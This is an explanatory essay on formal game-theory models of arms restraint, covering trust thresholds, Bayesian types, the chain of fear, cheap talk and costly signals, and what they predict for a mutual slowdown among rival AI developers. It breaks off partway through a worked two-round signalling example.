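# Incomplete information and trust in formal models of arms restraint, and what they predict for a mutual AI slowdown

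## Why rivals who both prefer restraint may still race

An arms race is a contest in which rivals build up their weapons in response to each other. Some races start because one side wants to dominate. Writers on international politics have long argued that others start because neither rival can be sure of the other, even though both would prefer that neither armed. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, makes that argument precise enough to check. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) applied it to enemies with common interests and to "partners who distrust or disagree with each other". He warned that the theory assumes people calculate their advantage consistently, and that its results may be a good approximation of real behaviour or a caricature of it.

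The same problem faces the companies and governments that develop artificial intelligence. In a mutual AI slowdown, two or more rival developers each slow or stop the advance of their systems' capabilities, expecting the others to do the same. Doing so is restraint, and the opposite is racing. For a firm, restraint might mean postponing a larger training run or moving staff and computing power away from capability research. A firm that delays a product while it trains the successor at full speed is still racing. A government can slow its own projects, but it must also hold back the companies under its jurisdiction, for example through licences or limits on computing power, so its restraint depends on how well they comply. A slowdown does not require a treaty. Schelling counted manoeuvres such as giving up strategic territory as bargaining, and a developer that visibly holds back in the hope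 that others will follow is bargaining tacitly in the same way.

### Two games that look alike

Two players each choose between restraint and racing without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below give the value of each of the four possible outcomes to one player, and the other player's values mirror them.

| Outcome for a player | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Assurance game, severe loss |
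|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| It races, the rival restrains | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It restrains, the rival races | 0 | 0 | −8 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing earns 4 points instead of 3 against a restrained rival, and 1 instead of 0 against a racing one. Both players therefore race and get 1 each, though both would get 3 if they held back. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1. Racing is one point better at every value of *p*, so even a player who is certain that its rival will hold back still races, and no amount of trust can help. Penalties or repeated play might help. If each player responds to a betrayal by racing in every later round, a player who betrays its rival gains one point in that round but loses two in each round after it.

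The assurance game swaps the two highest payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, so mutual restraint is the best outcome for both sides, though each still prefers to race if the other does. It is also called the stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau that *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) retells. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag, which is the meal each of them likes best. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a meal he likes less and the others get nothing. A hunter who is sure the others will stay has no reason to leave, but he may worry that one of them doesn't understand the situation, lacks self-control, or doubts a third hunter. Voicing that worry makes the problem worse, because it gives the others a reason to expect him to leave.

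An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player would gain by changing only its own. The one-round prisoner's dilemma has a single equilibrium, mutual racing. The assurance game has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Trust matters because which of these the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

Rivals can easily overlook the better outcome, in which both hold back. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways that Britain and Russia might build near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone, or if both built, but not if neither did. He favoured building because Britain would waste a good deal of money if both built, but would be much worse off if only Russia did.

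Which game describes a real rivalry is a contested question of fact. *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2006), a review of a book on trust between states, observes that analysts usually assume a prisoner's dilemma. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both games are usually inadequate models and that theorists need better accounts of how states enforce agreements without a world government. That objection has force, because a game with two players, two actions and one round leaves out a great deal. But the small games isolate whether a player who felt sure of its rival's restraint would want to match it, and a richer model has to keep that question.

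### How much confidence restraint needs

In the assurance game, with *p* again the probability that the rival restrains, the two choices are worth:

- restraint: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- racing: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*

Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 1 + 2*p*, that is, when the probability *p* that the rival shows restraint is at least 0.5. This minimum probability is the trust threshold.

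If the payoff from being left behind is −8, as in the last column of the table, restraint is worth 4*p* − 8(1 − *p*), or 12*p* − 8, while the value of racing is unchanged. The condition becomes 12*p* − 8 ≥ 1 + 2*p*, so 10*p* ≥ 9, and the threshold rises to 0.9. Both players still like mutual restraint best, but a player who thinks its rival is 80 per cent likely to show restraint will race.

*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay 2013) gives the general form. If *w* is what a player saves by racing when its rival races, and *b* is what it gains by matching a restrained rival instead of exploiting it, the threshold is *w*/(*w* + *b*). In the first example *w* and *b* are both 1, so the threshold is one half. In the second *w* is 9 and *b* is still 1, so it is nine tenths. The threshold falls when being left behind does less harm or when leading alone is less attractive.

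The American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb was partly about *w*. Jervis recounts that opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would make catastrophe almost certain. The two sides could have agreed on the odds of Soviet restraint and still disagreed about the programme. Jervis finds a similar difference between Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had revealed itself, but Austria was surrounded by strong neighbours and could not.

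Making mutual racing worse also lowers the threshold, but only up to a point. If a race is so destructive that a player would rather lose it than run it, the game becomes chicken. In chicken, a player who expects its rival to race does best to hold back, so each tries to convince the other that it never will. People who think an unrestrained AI race would end in disaster for everyone may be describing chicken without realizing it. In that game, shared fear of the disaster does not by itself produce restraint, and it can give an advantage to whichever side seems less afraid.

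### What a player may not know

The probability *p* combines different kinds of uncertainty. A player may be unsure of its rival's intentions (whether the rival would match restraint or exploit it), its capabilities (what it has already built and how strong it is), or its current actions. For example, an AI company could be right about a competitor's wishes but not know how good the competitor's unreleased model is, or it could know both and still be unable to tell whether the competitor began a large training run last week.

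The balance between misjudging intentions and misjudging capabilities has varied over time. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, cites the historian Ernest May's view that before the First World War the powers read one another's intentions more accurately than their capabilities. Jervis judges that before the Second, the misjudgments of capability were less bad and those of intention worse. He also notes that the record is less clear because officials usually respond to a rival's unexpected and unwelcome action by concluding that they misread its motives, though they may have misread the situation it faced.

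The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Inspectors can report on capabilities and actions by counting missiles or, perhaps, computer chips. But Jervis points out that even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee that the other side will not become aggressive later. Intentions are harder to verify. Governments have sometimes asked their rivals directly about them, as Jervis says the United States asked Stalin after the Second World War. The answer to such a question is cheap talk, a message that the sender gives up nothing by sending and that binds nobody. The rival's private telegrams would be better evidence, but only until the rival learned that they were being read and began writing them with the other government in mind too.

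Being able to see actions makes restraint easier, even when intentions stay hidden. Suppose one player moves first and the other watches before choosing. If the first mover shows restraint, a rival that prefers mutual restraint will do the same, and one that prefers to exploit will race. If the first mover races, both kinds of rival will race. Let *t* be the chance that the rival prefers mutual restraint. In the milder assurance game, the first mover expects 4*t* from restraint and 1 from racing, so restraint is better if *t* is above 0.25. With the severe loss, the threshold is 0.75. The thresholds are higher, at 0.5 and 0.9, when neither player can see the other's move, because the first mover might then race alone and get 3. A rival that watches removes that possibility by racing in response.

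### Types, beliefs and evidence

Theorists model hidden intentions by giving each player a type, a set of characteristics that it knows but its rival does not. Two types are enough for most purposes. A trustworthy type has the payoffs of the assurance game and prefers mutual restraint to exploiting a restrained rival. An aggressive type has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and races even when it is sure the rival will hold back. Trust is the probability that a player assigns to its rival being trustworthy. Wheeler (2008) quotes a similar definition from the political scientist Andrew Kydd, who defines trust as the belief that the other side prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting one's own side.

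Wheeler does not think this captures trust. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Hollis, he argues that a self-interested calculator can never pass up a chance to gain by exploiting someone, while real trust depends on people being willing to pass it up. The criticism applies to the prisoner's dilemma, but in the assurance game a trustworthy player has no such chance, because it gains more from cooperating than from exploiting. Believing that a rival has these preferences may not deserve the word "trust", but the models need only an estimate of how likely the rival is to have them.

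That number is not the same as *p*. A trustworthy rival may race because it is afraid, so the chance that the rival is trustworthy can be higher than the chance that it restrains. Suppose that each player is trustworthy with probability 0.7, independently of the other, and that both know the figure. This starting estimate is the prior belief. If all trustworthy players restrain, each player faces a restrained rival with probability 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, trustworthy players do best to restrain and aggressive ones to race. Every type is then doing the best it can given its beliefs about the rival's type and behaviour, and theorists call such a set of strategies a Bayesian equilibrium. (Universal racing is another one: a trustworthy player who expects even trustworthy rivals to race will race too.)

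With a threshold of 0.9, the good equilibrium disappears. Even if every trustworthy player restrained, the chance that a rival would restrain would be only 0.7, so trustworthy players race as well. Both players are trustworthy with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, so in nearly half of pairings, two players who both want restraint above all race each other.

Evidence can move beliefs. Bayes's rule, which gives the equilibrium its name, says how far. Suppose that a player watches whether its rival cancels some weapons project, and that a trustworthy rival would cancel it 80 per cent of the time and an aggressive one 20 per cent. If the rival cancels, the probability that it is trustworthy rises from 0.7 to

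(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.56 / 0.62 ≈ 0.90,

just enough to clear the higher threshold, provided that trustworthy rivals do then restrain. If the rival keeps the project, trust falls to about 0.37.

How much a player can learn about its rival depends on how differently the types behave. In a separating equilibrium, each type acts differently, so actions reveal types. If only trustworthy players cancelled, for example, a single cancellation would show that a player was trustworthy. In a pooling equilibrium, both types act alike, and the observer is left with its prior belief. The race in the high-threshold example is a pooling outcome. Both types arm, so a player learns nothing about a rival's aims from seeing it arm. Escaping a pooling equilibrium usually takes a costly signal, a gesture that an aggressive type would lose or risk too much by copying. Kydd (2000) works out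 when such gestures succeed in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*.

Rivals can be unsure about military technology as well as about each other's character. Acharya and Ramsay study players who cannot tell whether the current technology favours attack, and so do not know which of the two games they are in. They call a state trustworthy if its best reply to cooperation in a given situation is to cooperate, so the same government can be trustworthy under one technology and not under another. AI developers face this kind of doubt too. If nobody knows whether a six-month lead would be decisive, developers cannot tell how tempting it would be to take one.

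### The spiral and deterrence models

Robert Jervis described the practical difficulty in a 1976 book, long before most of this mathematics, and in 1988 restated it as a contrast between two accounts of how wars begin. In the spiral model, each side wrongly sees the other as a menace, makes threats to protect itself, and so confirms the other's fears. In the deterrence model, the danger is that an aggressor underestimates the resolve of states content with the status quo, and those states may encourage the mistake by offering compromises that look like weakness. The spiral model drew on the image of the First World War, and the deterrence model on that of the Second.

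The spiral and deterrence models lead to opposite advice, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's 2017 course handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*. Under the spiral model, a state should conciliate because punishment provokes its rival, while under the deterrence model, it should stand firm because appeasement provokes its rival. The right choice depends mainly on whether the other state is an aggressor and whether it knows that it is one. Concessions are also more dangerous if they add to the rival's power to take more. Conceding a lead in AI might do this, if better systems speed up the building of the next ones.

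In Jervis's view, hawks and doves disagree less about theory than about what the other side wants. If the rival is a trustworthy type but frightened, the spiral model applies, and threats push its estimate of the chance that one will show restraint below the threshold at which it would do the same. If the rival is an aggressive type, restraint only gives it a lead.

Policymakers often underestimate the harm from one of these errors. Richard Perle, then an aide to Senator Henry Jackson, argued that if Americans were in doubt about Soviet intentions they should build up their arms, because if the Soviets proved peaceful, the only loss would be money. In the game where the rival watches and replies, the loss is the difference between mutual restraint and mutual racing, 3 points in the example, and the price of the weapons is only part of it. In a related error, a government convinced that its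 rival knows it is harmless takes any arming by that rival as proof of aggression. Jervis illustrates this with a 1949 Senate hearing in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a nation planning aggression had reason to fear the NATO treaty. In Bayesian terms, Acheson assigned zero probability to a peaceful rival feeling threatened.

Awareness of the spiral can lead leaders to underestimate an aggressor. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War. A visible spiral also does not show that fear is the cause. Hostility between the United States and Japan grew step by step through the 1930s, but Jervis argues that their threats mostly revealed aims that were already incompatible. Even the two world wars only loosely fit the models they are used to illustrate. He thinks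 the Second would have happened without the misperception, since both sides preferred fighting to the concessions that peace required.

Two types of rival may also be too few. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, points out that the deterrence model assumes a rival that is greedy and secure, and that knows the defender means no harm. Neither this model nor the spiral model covers a state that is both greedy and insecure, which threats may frighten and concessions may tempt. Jervis advises governments that cannot resolve their doubts about a rival to look for policies that combine firmness with credible reassurance, so that a wrong guess is not disastrous. He conceded that nobody had fully worked out how to do this. Glaser observes that a government may need the same combination when it faces a greedy and insecure rival, even if it has no doubt about what that rival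 wants.

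## Theory: how a small doubt can set off an arms race

In the game with two types, trustworthy players can show restraint even if a few players are aggressive. If the trust threshold is 0.9 and 95 per cent of players are trustworthy, the trustworthy ones can hold back and accept an occasional betrayal. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, drop the assumption that all trustworthy players are alike. In their model, an arms race can be certain even though each player thinks its rival is very unlikely to be aggressive.

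The idea goes back to Schelling's story of a householder who takes a gun downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, or because he thinks the householder expects him to shoot, and so on. Schelling's formal version relied on false alarms, which might lead a player to attack by mistake. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, doubt about what the rival wants produces the same spiral without anybody making a mistake.

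### The chain of fear

Two players decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. A player that arms alone gains *μ*, and one that stays unarmed against an armed rival loses *d*. Arming costs *c*, and each player knows its own *c* but not its rival's.

| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Player restrains | 0 | −*d* |
| Player arms | *μ* − *c* | −*c* |

The cost *c* covers money and whatever else the leader could have done with the resources, such as reducing poverty, minus any prestige or political reward from the weapon. A leader who enjoys being strong therefore has a low *c*. Each player's cost is drawn independently from the same distribution, which both players know, and *F*(*c*) is the share of players whose cost is *c* or less. Baliga and Sjöström assume that every cost is below *d*, so nobody would choose to be unarmed against an armed rival. Players with a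 cost below *μ* are aggressive types, because they gain from arming even if the rival restrains. The others have the payoffs of the assurance game and like mutual restraint best.

If the rival restrains with probability *p*, a player's average payoff is −(1 − *p*)*d* from restraint and *pμ* − *c* from arming. The player therefore arms when its cost *c* is below *pμ* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Suppose that players' costs of arming are spread evenly from 0 to 10, that arming alone gains a player 1, and that being caught unarmed loses it 12. The 10 per cent of players with a cost below 1 always arm. A player with a cost of 2 would restrain if it were sure that its rival would too. But it knows that there is at least a 10 per cent chance of meeting an armed rival, so restraint loses it at least 1.2 on average. If only the players with costs below 1 arm, arming loses it 1.1 on average, which is its cost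 of 2 minus the 0.9 it expects from a 90 per cent chance of gaining 1. So it arms, and so does every player with a cost below 2.1.

Now 21 per cent of players arm, which frightens those with slightly higher costs. If everyone with a cost below *c* arms, the next cutoff is

*c*′ = *μ* + (*d* − *μ*)*F*(*c*) = 1 + 1.1*c*.

The cost below which a player arms rises from 2.1 to 3.31, 4.64, 6.11, 7.72 and 9.49, and the next step passes 10, so every player arms. Even the most peaceful player, with a cost of 10, arms, though it would have held back if it had thought its rival even 20 per cent likely to do the same. The players reason through all these steps before either has built anything. Each then bears its full cost of arming, 5 on average, and gains no advantage over its rival.

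Making aggressive types rarer slows the chain in this example but doesn't stop it. If a player gains only 0.1 by arming when the other doesn't, then only 1 per cent of players always arm, and the rule becomes *c*′ = 0.1 + 1.19*c*. The chain still reaches everybody, in 17 steps instead of seven.

The outcome depends on the multiplier condition, *F*(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*. Under this condition, if a player expects everyone with a lower cost to arm, its expected loss from staying unarmed is at least its own cost. In the example, *F*(*c*)*d* is 1.2*c*, so the condition holds for every cost. Baliga and Sjöström prove that when the condition holds, universal arming is the only Bayesian equilibrium for any *μ* above zero, however small. When it fails and *μ* is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some players stay unarmed.

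It fails if players with low costs are rare enough. Suppose the share of players with a cost below *c* is (*c*/10)² instead of *c*/10, with the loss still 12 and the gain from arming alone back at 1. Again 1 per cent of players always arm, but this time the chain can stop at a cost of 1.14, with 1.3 per cent of players armed. Universal arming is still an equilibrium, because everyone still prefers to arm against an armed rival. So the same number of aggressive types can make a race certain or lead to hardly any arming, depending on how many players are nearly aggressive.

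That explains the contrast with the two-type case. Suppose that a tenth of players always arm and the other nine tenths all have a cost of 5. If those nine tenths restrain, each loses 1.2 on average, whereas one that armed would lose 4.1, so restraint holds. The fear doesn't spread because nobody else's cost is close enough to that of the aggressive types. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that their result requires a lot of uncertainty about how much the rival minds arming, even if there is almost none about which outcome it likes best.

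The chain of fear also requires each player to be uncertain about the other's cost. It depends on each side worrying about the other's worries, so openness by one side is enough to end it. In the original example, suppose one player's cost becomes public. If it is above 2.1, which happens 79 per cent of the time, there is an equilibrium in which that player restrains despite the 10 per cent risk. Its rival can work this out and, unless it is aggressive, will restrain too.

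The size of the loss matters just as much. If a player caught unarmed loses 6 instead of 12, the rule becomes *c*′ = 1 + 0.5*c*. The cutoff rises from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and settles at 2, so only 20 per cent of players arm. Players with a cost above 6 would rather be left behind than arm, and since they make up 40 per cent of the population, nobody can be more than 60 per cent sure of facing an armed rival. At that level of risk, players with costs above 4 also choose not to arm. Their restraint reassures players with costs above 3, then those above 2.5, and so on, until the falling threshold for restraint meets the rising cutoff for arming at 2.

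### Why words might stop it

Courts usually can't enforce arms treaties, so Baliga and Sjöström treat them as cheap talk. Such talk looks useless because every player, whatever it plans to do, wants its rival to hold back. If peaceful players said "Dove" and tough ones said "Hawk", the tough ones would frighten their rivals into arming, so they would do better to say "Dove" too. Baliga and Sjöström show that when the multiplier condition holds, an arms race is certain in any equilibrium with this simple division.

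They find a stranger pattern that works. The players with the lowest costs, whom they call very tough, say "Dove" and are lying. The normal players, with the highest costs, say "Dove" and mean it. Those in between, the fairly tough, say "Hawk". What happens next depends on the pair of messages:

- After two Hawks, both players restrain, because each has shown that it is tough but not aggressive.
- After one Hawk and one Dove, both arm.
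- After two Doves, normal players restrain and very tough players arm.

A fairly tough player says "Hawk" because it mostly wants to do whatever its rival does, and after saying "Hawk" it always knows what that will be. A very tough player says "Dove" because it wants an unarmed rival, and "Dove" is the better way to get one. A normal player also says "Dove", because it dislikes arming so much that it would rather risk meeting a liar.

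The original example has too many aggressive types for this. With 10 per cent of them, the equations that separate the three groups have no solution, and the limit for these numbers is about 8 per cent. With 1 per cent (a gain of 0.1 from arming alone), the very tough are the 15 per cent of players with costs below 1.53, the fairly tough are the 5 per cent with costs from 1.53 to 2.05, and everyone else is normal. The average payoffs for one player from each group are:

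| Cost of arming | Say Dove, then arm | Say Dove, then restrain if the rival also says Dove | Say Hawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (very tough) | −0.42 | −1.86 | −0.47 |
| 1.8 (fairly tough) | −1.72 | −1.93 | −1.71 |
| 5 (normal) | −4.92 | −2.10 | −4.74 |

Each type of player does best by sending the message the equilibrium assigns to it, though the fairly tough type does only slightly better than it would with its best alternative. All three types do better than they would without talk, when a race is certain and each bears its own cost of arming.

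After both players say "Dove", each knows that its rival is either very tough or normal, and puts the chance of very tough at 16 per cent. That chance is high enough to make any player with a cost below about 2.02 arm. Players with costs between 2.02 and 2.05 would be the next to arm, but they would have said "Hawk", so neither player can be one of them. This gap in the range of costs stops the fear from spreading to players with higher costs.

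In this example both players restrain 63 per cent of the time, both arm 12 per cent of the time, and in the remaining 24 per cent or so a very tough player arms against a normal one that believed it. Baliga and Sjöström prove that every cheap-talk equilibrium includes such betrayals unless it makes an arms race certain, because an aggressive player, one that would arm even against a rival it knew to be restrained, will never identify itself. Only about one in fifteen of the players that lie are aggressive in this sense. The rest arm because they don't trust the other side's "Dove" message.

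Baliga and Sjöström's main result is that as aggressive types become rarer, talk can cut the chance of a race from one to almost zero. The chance falls slowly in this example, and with one aggressive player in a thousand, both sides restrain only about 85 per cent of the time. The players may also settle on a different equilibrium. There is always one in which they ignore what they hear and everybody arms. In another, talk still conveys information, but both sides restrain only about half the time when aggressive types are very rare.

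Baliga and Sjöström give a historical example of each of the three strategies. Their sincere dove is Britain in 1912, which hoped that friendly talks would prevent a battleship race with Germany. Their insincere dove is Hitler in 1935, who agreed to limit his fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's. Their hawk is Ronald Reagan, who denounced the Soviet Union and later reached successful arms agreements with it. These cases illustrate the strategies but are weak evidence for the equilibrium, because it is easy to sort leaders into types once we know what they did. Reagan is also an awkward fit, because in the model a hawk gets restraint only from another hawk.

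### When a third party does the talking

The same payoffs can produce a spiral or its opposite, depending on their relative size. Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, allow for some players who always arm and some who never do. If the loss *d* from being caught unarmed is greater than the gain *μ* from arming alone, a player is more inclined to arm when its rival is more likely to arm. Economists call such actions strategic complements, and they produce the spiral model. If *μ* is greater than *d*, the actions are strategic substitutes. A player is then more inclined to back down if its rival is armed and to arm if its rival is weak, much as in the deterrence model. In this case, players between the two extremes are in a game of chicken.

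With a loss of 1 and a gain of 6, for example, the cutoff rule is *c*′ = 6 − 0.5*c*, and 40 per cent of players arm. Fear still spreads, but differently. Some players are almost sure to restrain, and fear of an aggressive rival makes them back down. This encourages players who are almost aggressive to arm.

Baliga and Sjöström then add an extremist who can only talk in public. The extremist knows how player A feels about arming, and everybody knows what the extremist wants. A provocateur is an extremist who wants A to arm and its rival, B, to restrain itself. With strategic complements, the players should listen to a provocateur even though they know its aims.

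In the example with a loss of 6, where each player arms 20 per cent of the time and both restrain 64 per cent of the time, the provocateur speaks up only when A is wavering, with a cost of arming between 2.16 and 4. On hearing the provocation, B concludes that A is about to arm, and arms too unless its own cost is above 6. A now faces a 60 per cent chance of an armed rival, which is enough to make any player with a cost below 4 arm. A therefore arms, as B expected, but only because B was likely to act on that expectation.

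Even if the provocateur says nothing, B becomes a little more likely to arm than if the provocateur didn't exist. B learns from the silence that A is not one of the waverers, all of whom would have shown restraint without a provocateur. Overall, the provocateur's presence lowers the chance of mutual restraint from 64 to 46 per cent. A and B can't easily agree to ignore the provocation, because each would urge the other to stay calm whatever it planned to do itself. A leader who lets a provocation pass may also look weak at home, and Baliga and Sjöström show that a large enough political reward for retaliating can leave conflict as the only outcome consistent with the players' reasoning.

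A pacifist has no such power when actions are complements. It wants both sides to show restraint, so it would always send the calming message, and the message therefore carries no information. When actions are strategic substitutes, the provocateur is powerless, but a pacifist can get A to back down by holding something like a peace rally when A is tough but can be deterred. B then becomes more hawkish because it expects A to yield. Baliga and Sjöström cannot say whether this makes peace more likely overall, but A would be better off without the rally.

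### Do peaceful rivals need to make a mistake?

Jervis thought spirals happen partly because the people in them do not understand them. Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) was an early formal challenge to that view. Kydd asked when a military build-up should make a perfectly rational observer more suspicious. In his model, a state is either greedy or a security seeker. Each state gathers imperfect intelligence about the other, which leaves it either trusting or fearful, and its rival doesn't know which of the two it is. The states choose whether to build weapons and may later go to war.

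The second layer of doubt creates the spiral. Suppose that out of 100 possible rivals, 30 are greedy, 30 are security seekers who are afraid, and 40 are security seekers who are not. If the greedy and the fearful build and the others do not, seeing a rival build raises the chance that it is greedy from 30 to 50 per cent. It is reasonable for the observer to become more worried, even though half of the rivals who build are only afraid. A rival that does not build shows that it is a security seeker, so suspicion can also spiral downwards. Kydd finds that weak states, and states for which racing and war are expensive, are especially likely to hold back to send this signal.

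Kydd agrees with Baliga and Sjöström that rational, peaceful states can end up racing, but they disagree about how much doubt it takes. In Kydd's model, greedy states have to be reasonably common. Baliga and Sjöström point out that if greedy states are rare enough, security seekers in his model have no reason to arm. This is because Kydd uses a few distinct types instead of a continuous range of costs, and the gap between types stops fear from spreading. The two models also differ on whether talk can be informative. Kydd remarks that a concession with no military value would be cheap talk, which an aggressive state would readily copy. He concludes that a concession must carry some risk to be persuasive, an idea that underlies his later work on reassurance. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, players can learn from cheap talk because those with intermediate costs care more about matching their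 rival than about calming it.

Acharya and Ramsay are more pessimistic than either. In their model, each state separately estimates, with a small error, whether technology favours attack or defence. Neither state ever cooperates, even when both are certain that defence has the advantage (which makes theirs an assurance game) and certain that the other is certain.

The proof supposes that some states cooperate and considers the lowest estimate at which any of them would. A state with that estimate thinks its rival's estimate is as likely to be lower as higher, and a rival with a lower estimate will race. The state therefore cannot be more than 50 per cent confident of restraint. If the trust threshold is above one half, it races too, which contradicts the assumption that it would cooperate. The same argument rules out any other lowest estimate, so no state cooperates. With errors of this kind,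 states can still cooperate if the threshold is below one half. In an example with a threshold of one third, Acharya and Ramsay find that states cooperate once their estimate of the defence's advantage is a little over twice the largest possible error.

Talk mostly fails in this setting. Acharya and Ramsay show that it has no effect if only one side can speak, however many messages that side can send. When both sides can speak but each has only two possible messages, their proof that talk fails covers only trust thresholds above seven eighths. They say they have no general result, so some richer conversation might work.

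They trace the disagreement with Baliga and Sjöström to what the secret is about. When each player's secret is its own cost, high-cost and low-cost players value the same message differently, so their messages can reveal which kind they are. When the secret is an estimate of a shared fact, that difference disappears and everyone has the same reason to sound reassuring. The distinction also explains how both models can make a race certain. Baliga and Sjöström cite work by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showing that a single equilibrium can result either from large independent differences between players or from closely matched information about something they share.

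Limits on arming also affect whether rivals can be honest with each other. *Pre-play Communication in Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Fey, Kim and Rothenberg, 2007) models players who choose how much to arm instead of whether to. Each wants to keep a certain margin over some fraction of its rival's arms, and only it knows how large a margin. Without a limit on arming, both can tell the truth, because each can always adjust to whatever the other does. A ceiling such as a budget makes honesty harder to sustain, and the player with the tighter ceiling does worse. Arming itself costs nothing in this model, which makes full honesty look easier than it probably is.

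*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, also finds that talk fails when it requires no sacrifice from the speaker. It models two groups whose members meet once per period and remember their last encounter only imperfectly. Only one side can speak before they act, and every kind of speaker wants the listener to be peaceful, so messages that require no sacrifice carry no information. Messages that do require a sacrifice can help, and a peaceful speaker sometimes sends such a message when it believes, perhaps wrongly, that the other side attacked last time.

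The paper is relevant here mainly for its results on publicity. If there is any chance that a paid message leaks, a leaked success can lead to permanent peace between the groups, and a leaked failure can lead to permanent conflict. Both outcomes are possible under the same conditions, and the model does not predict which will happen. The benefit of private messages is narrower than the paper's summary suggests. The paper counts a period as conflict if either side fights, so a message prevents conflict only when it costs enough that the sender then shows restraint.

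### What this predicts for an AI slowdown

For an AI developer, *c* is the net downside of racing. It includes the money spent and any extra danger the developer thinks its own racing creates, minus the satisfaction of being at the frontier. The loss *d* is what it suffers if it holds back while a rival races. Rare doubts would be enough to make a slowdown collapse if *c* varies widely and without gaps across developers, if neither side can see the other's *c*, and if even the most reluctant developer would rather race than be left behind.

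The last condition deserves the closest attention because the prediction is most sensitive when the loss from falling behind is close to the highest cost of racing. In the example with evenly spread costs and a gain of 1 from racing alone, 20 per cent of developers race when that loss is 6, 33 per cent when it is 8, 50 per cent when it is 9, and all of them when it is 10. A modest change in how bad it is to come second could therefore decide whether a slowdown holds. Some developers would probably accept second place if they could catch up within months or had a guaranteed share of what the leader built, but few would if a lead were permanent.

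Whether developers who worry about catastrophe act like the players who never arm depends on how they think a rival's racing affects the danger. A developer who says "they will build it anyway" believes that the danger is there regardless once a rival races, so part of the cost of racing disappears. If that part is 4 points for every developer, the effect is the same as adding 4 points to the loss from falling behind. A loss of 6 then works like a loss of 10, and everyone races. The 2004 model leaves this out by assuming that a player's cost is the same whatever its rival does, which Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge is a real restriction.

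There are also more than two developers. Suppose that each has five rivals and that a single racing rival inflicts the full loss of 6. The share that races then rises from 20 to 59 per cent, which includes almost every developer that fear could lead to race, and all six restrain less than 1 per cent of the time. Real losses probably depend on which rival gets ahead and by how much, so this is closer to a worst case. Still, two-player results are likely to overstate the prospects of a slowdown among many developers.

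Whether announcements would help depends on what the developers are unsure about. If each mostly wonders how much the others dislike racing, and very few would race against restrained rivals, talk could prevent many races, though it would also lead to some betrayals. A developer whose real preferences were plain to everyone could do more, since openness on one side is enough to keep doubt from escalating into a race. But if leading alone is worth a great deal (*μ* is high), many developers count as aggressive and the cheap-talk equilibrium disappears. If the developers instead doubt whether a lead in AI would be decisive, they are closer to Acharya and Ramsay's states, which may be sure of each other's good faith and still race. In that model even very accurate private estimates leave everyone racing, so better shared evidence about whether a lead is decisive would be enough only if it also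 lowered the trust threshold.

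## Theory: how costly gestures can build trust

Promises of restraint are cheap talk, and an aggressive player can make them too. In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the American psychologist Charles Osgood suggested that one side in the Cold War instead announce a small concession, carry it out without waiting for a deal, and invite the other side to respond in kind. If it did, larger concessions would follow. Meanwhile, each side would keep enough weapons to deter an attack.

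Under this plan, an aggressor could also make small concessions to collect large ones. Kydd modeled the plan formally in 2000 to find out when that would happen, and developed the model further in a 2005 book. His central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

### A small round before a large one

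Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a game with two rounds. In the opening round, two players who do not know each other's type choose at the same time between restraint and racing. Each then sees what the other did, revises how much it trusts the other, and chooses again in the main round. The opening round's payoffs are those of the main round multiplied by a weight, *α*, so if *α* is 0.1, the opening round matters a tenth as much.

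In the assurance game with a severe loss, a trustworthy player gets 4 from mutual restraint, 3 from racing alone, 1 from a race and −8 from being left behind. An aggressive player gets 3 from mutual restraint and 4 from racing alone, and the other two payoffs are the same. As before, trust is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.9, so a single round ends in a race.

Now add an opening round with a weight of 0.8. Suppose that trustworthy players restrain in it and aggressive ones race, and that in the main round a trustworthy player restrains only if both players restrained in the opening one. A trustworthy player then expects:

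- from opening with restraint: 0.8 × (0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 8) + (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1) = 3.42
- from opening with racing: 0.8 × (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1) + 1 = 2.92

An aggressive player that copies the gesture will exploit its rival in the main round. It expects:

- from opening with restraint: 0.8 × (0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 8) + (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1) = 2.86
- from opening with racing: 0.8 × (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1) + 1 = 3.48

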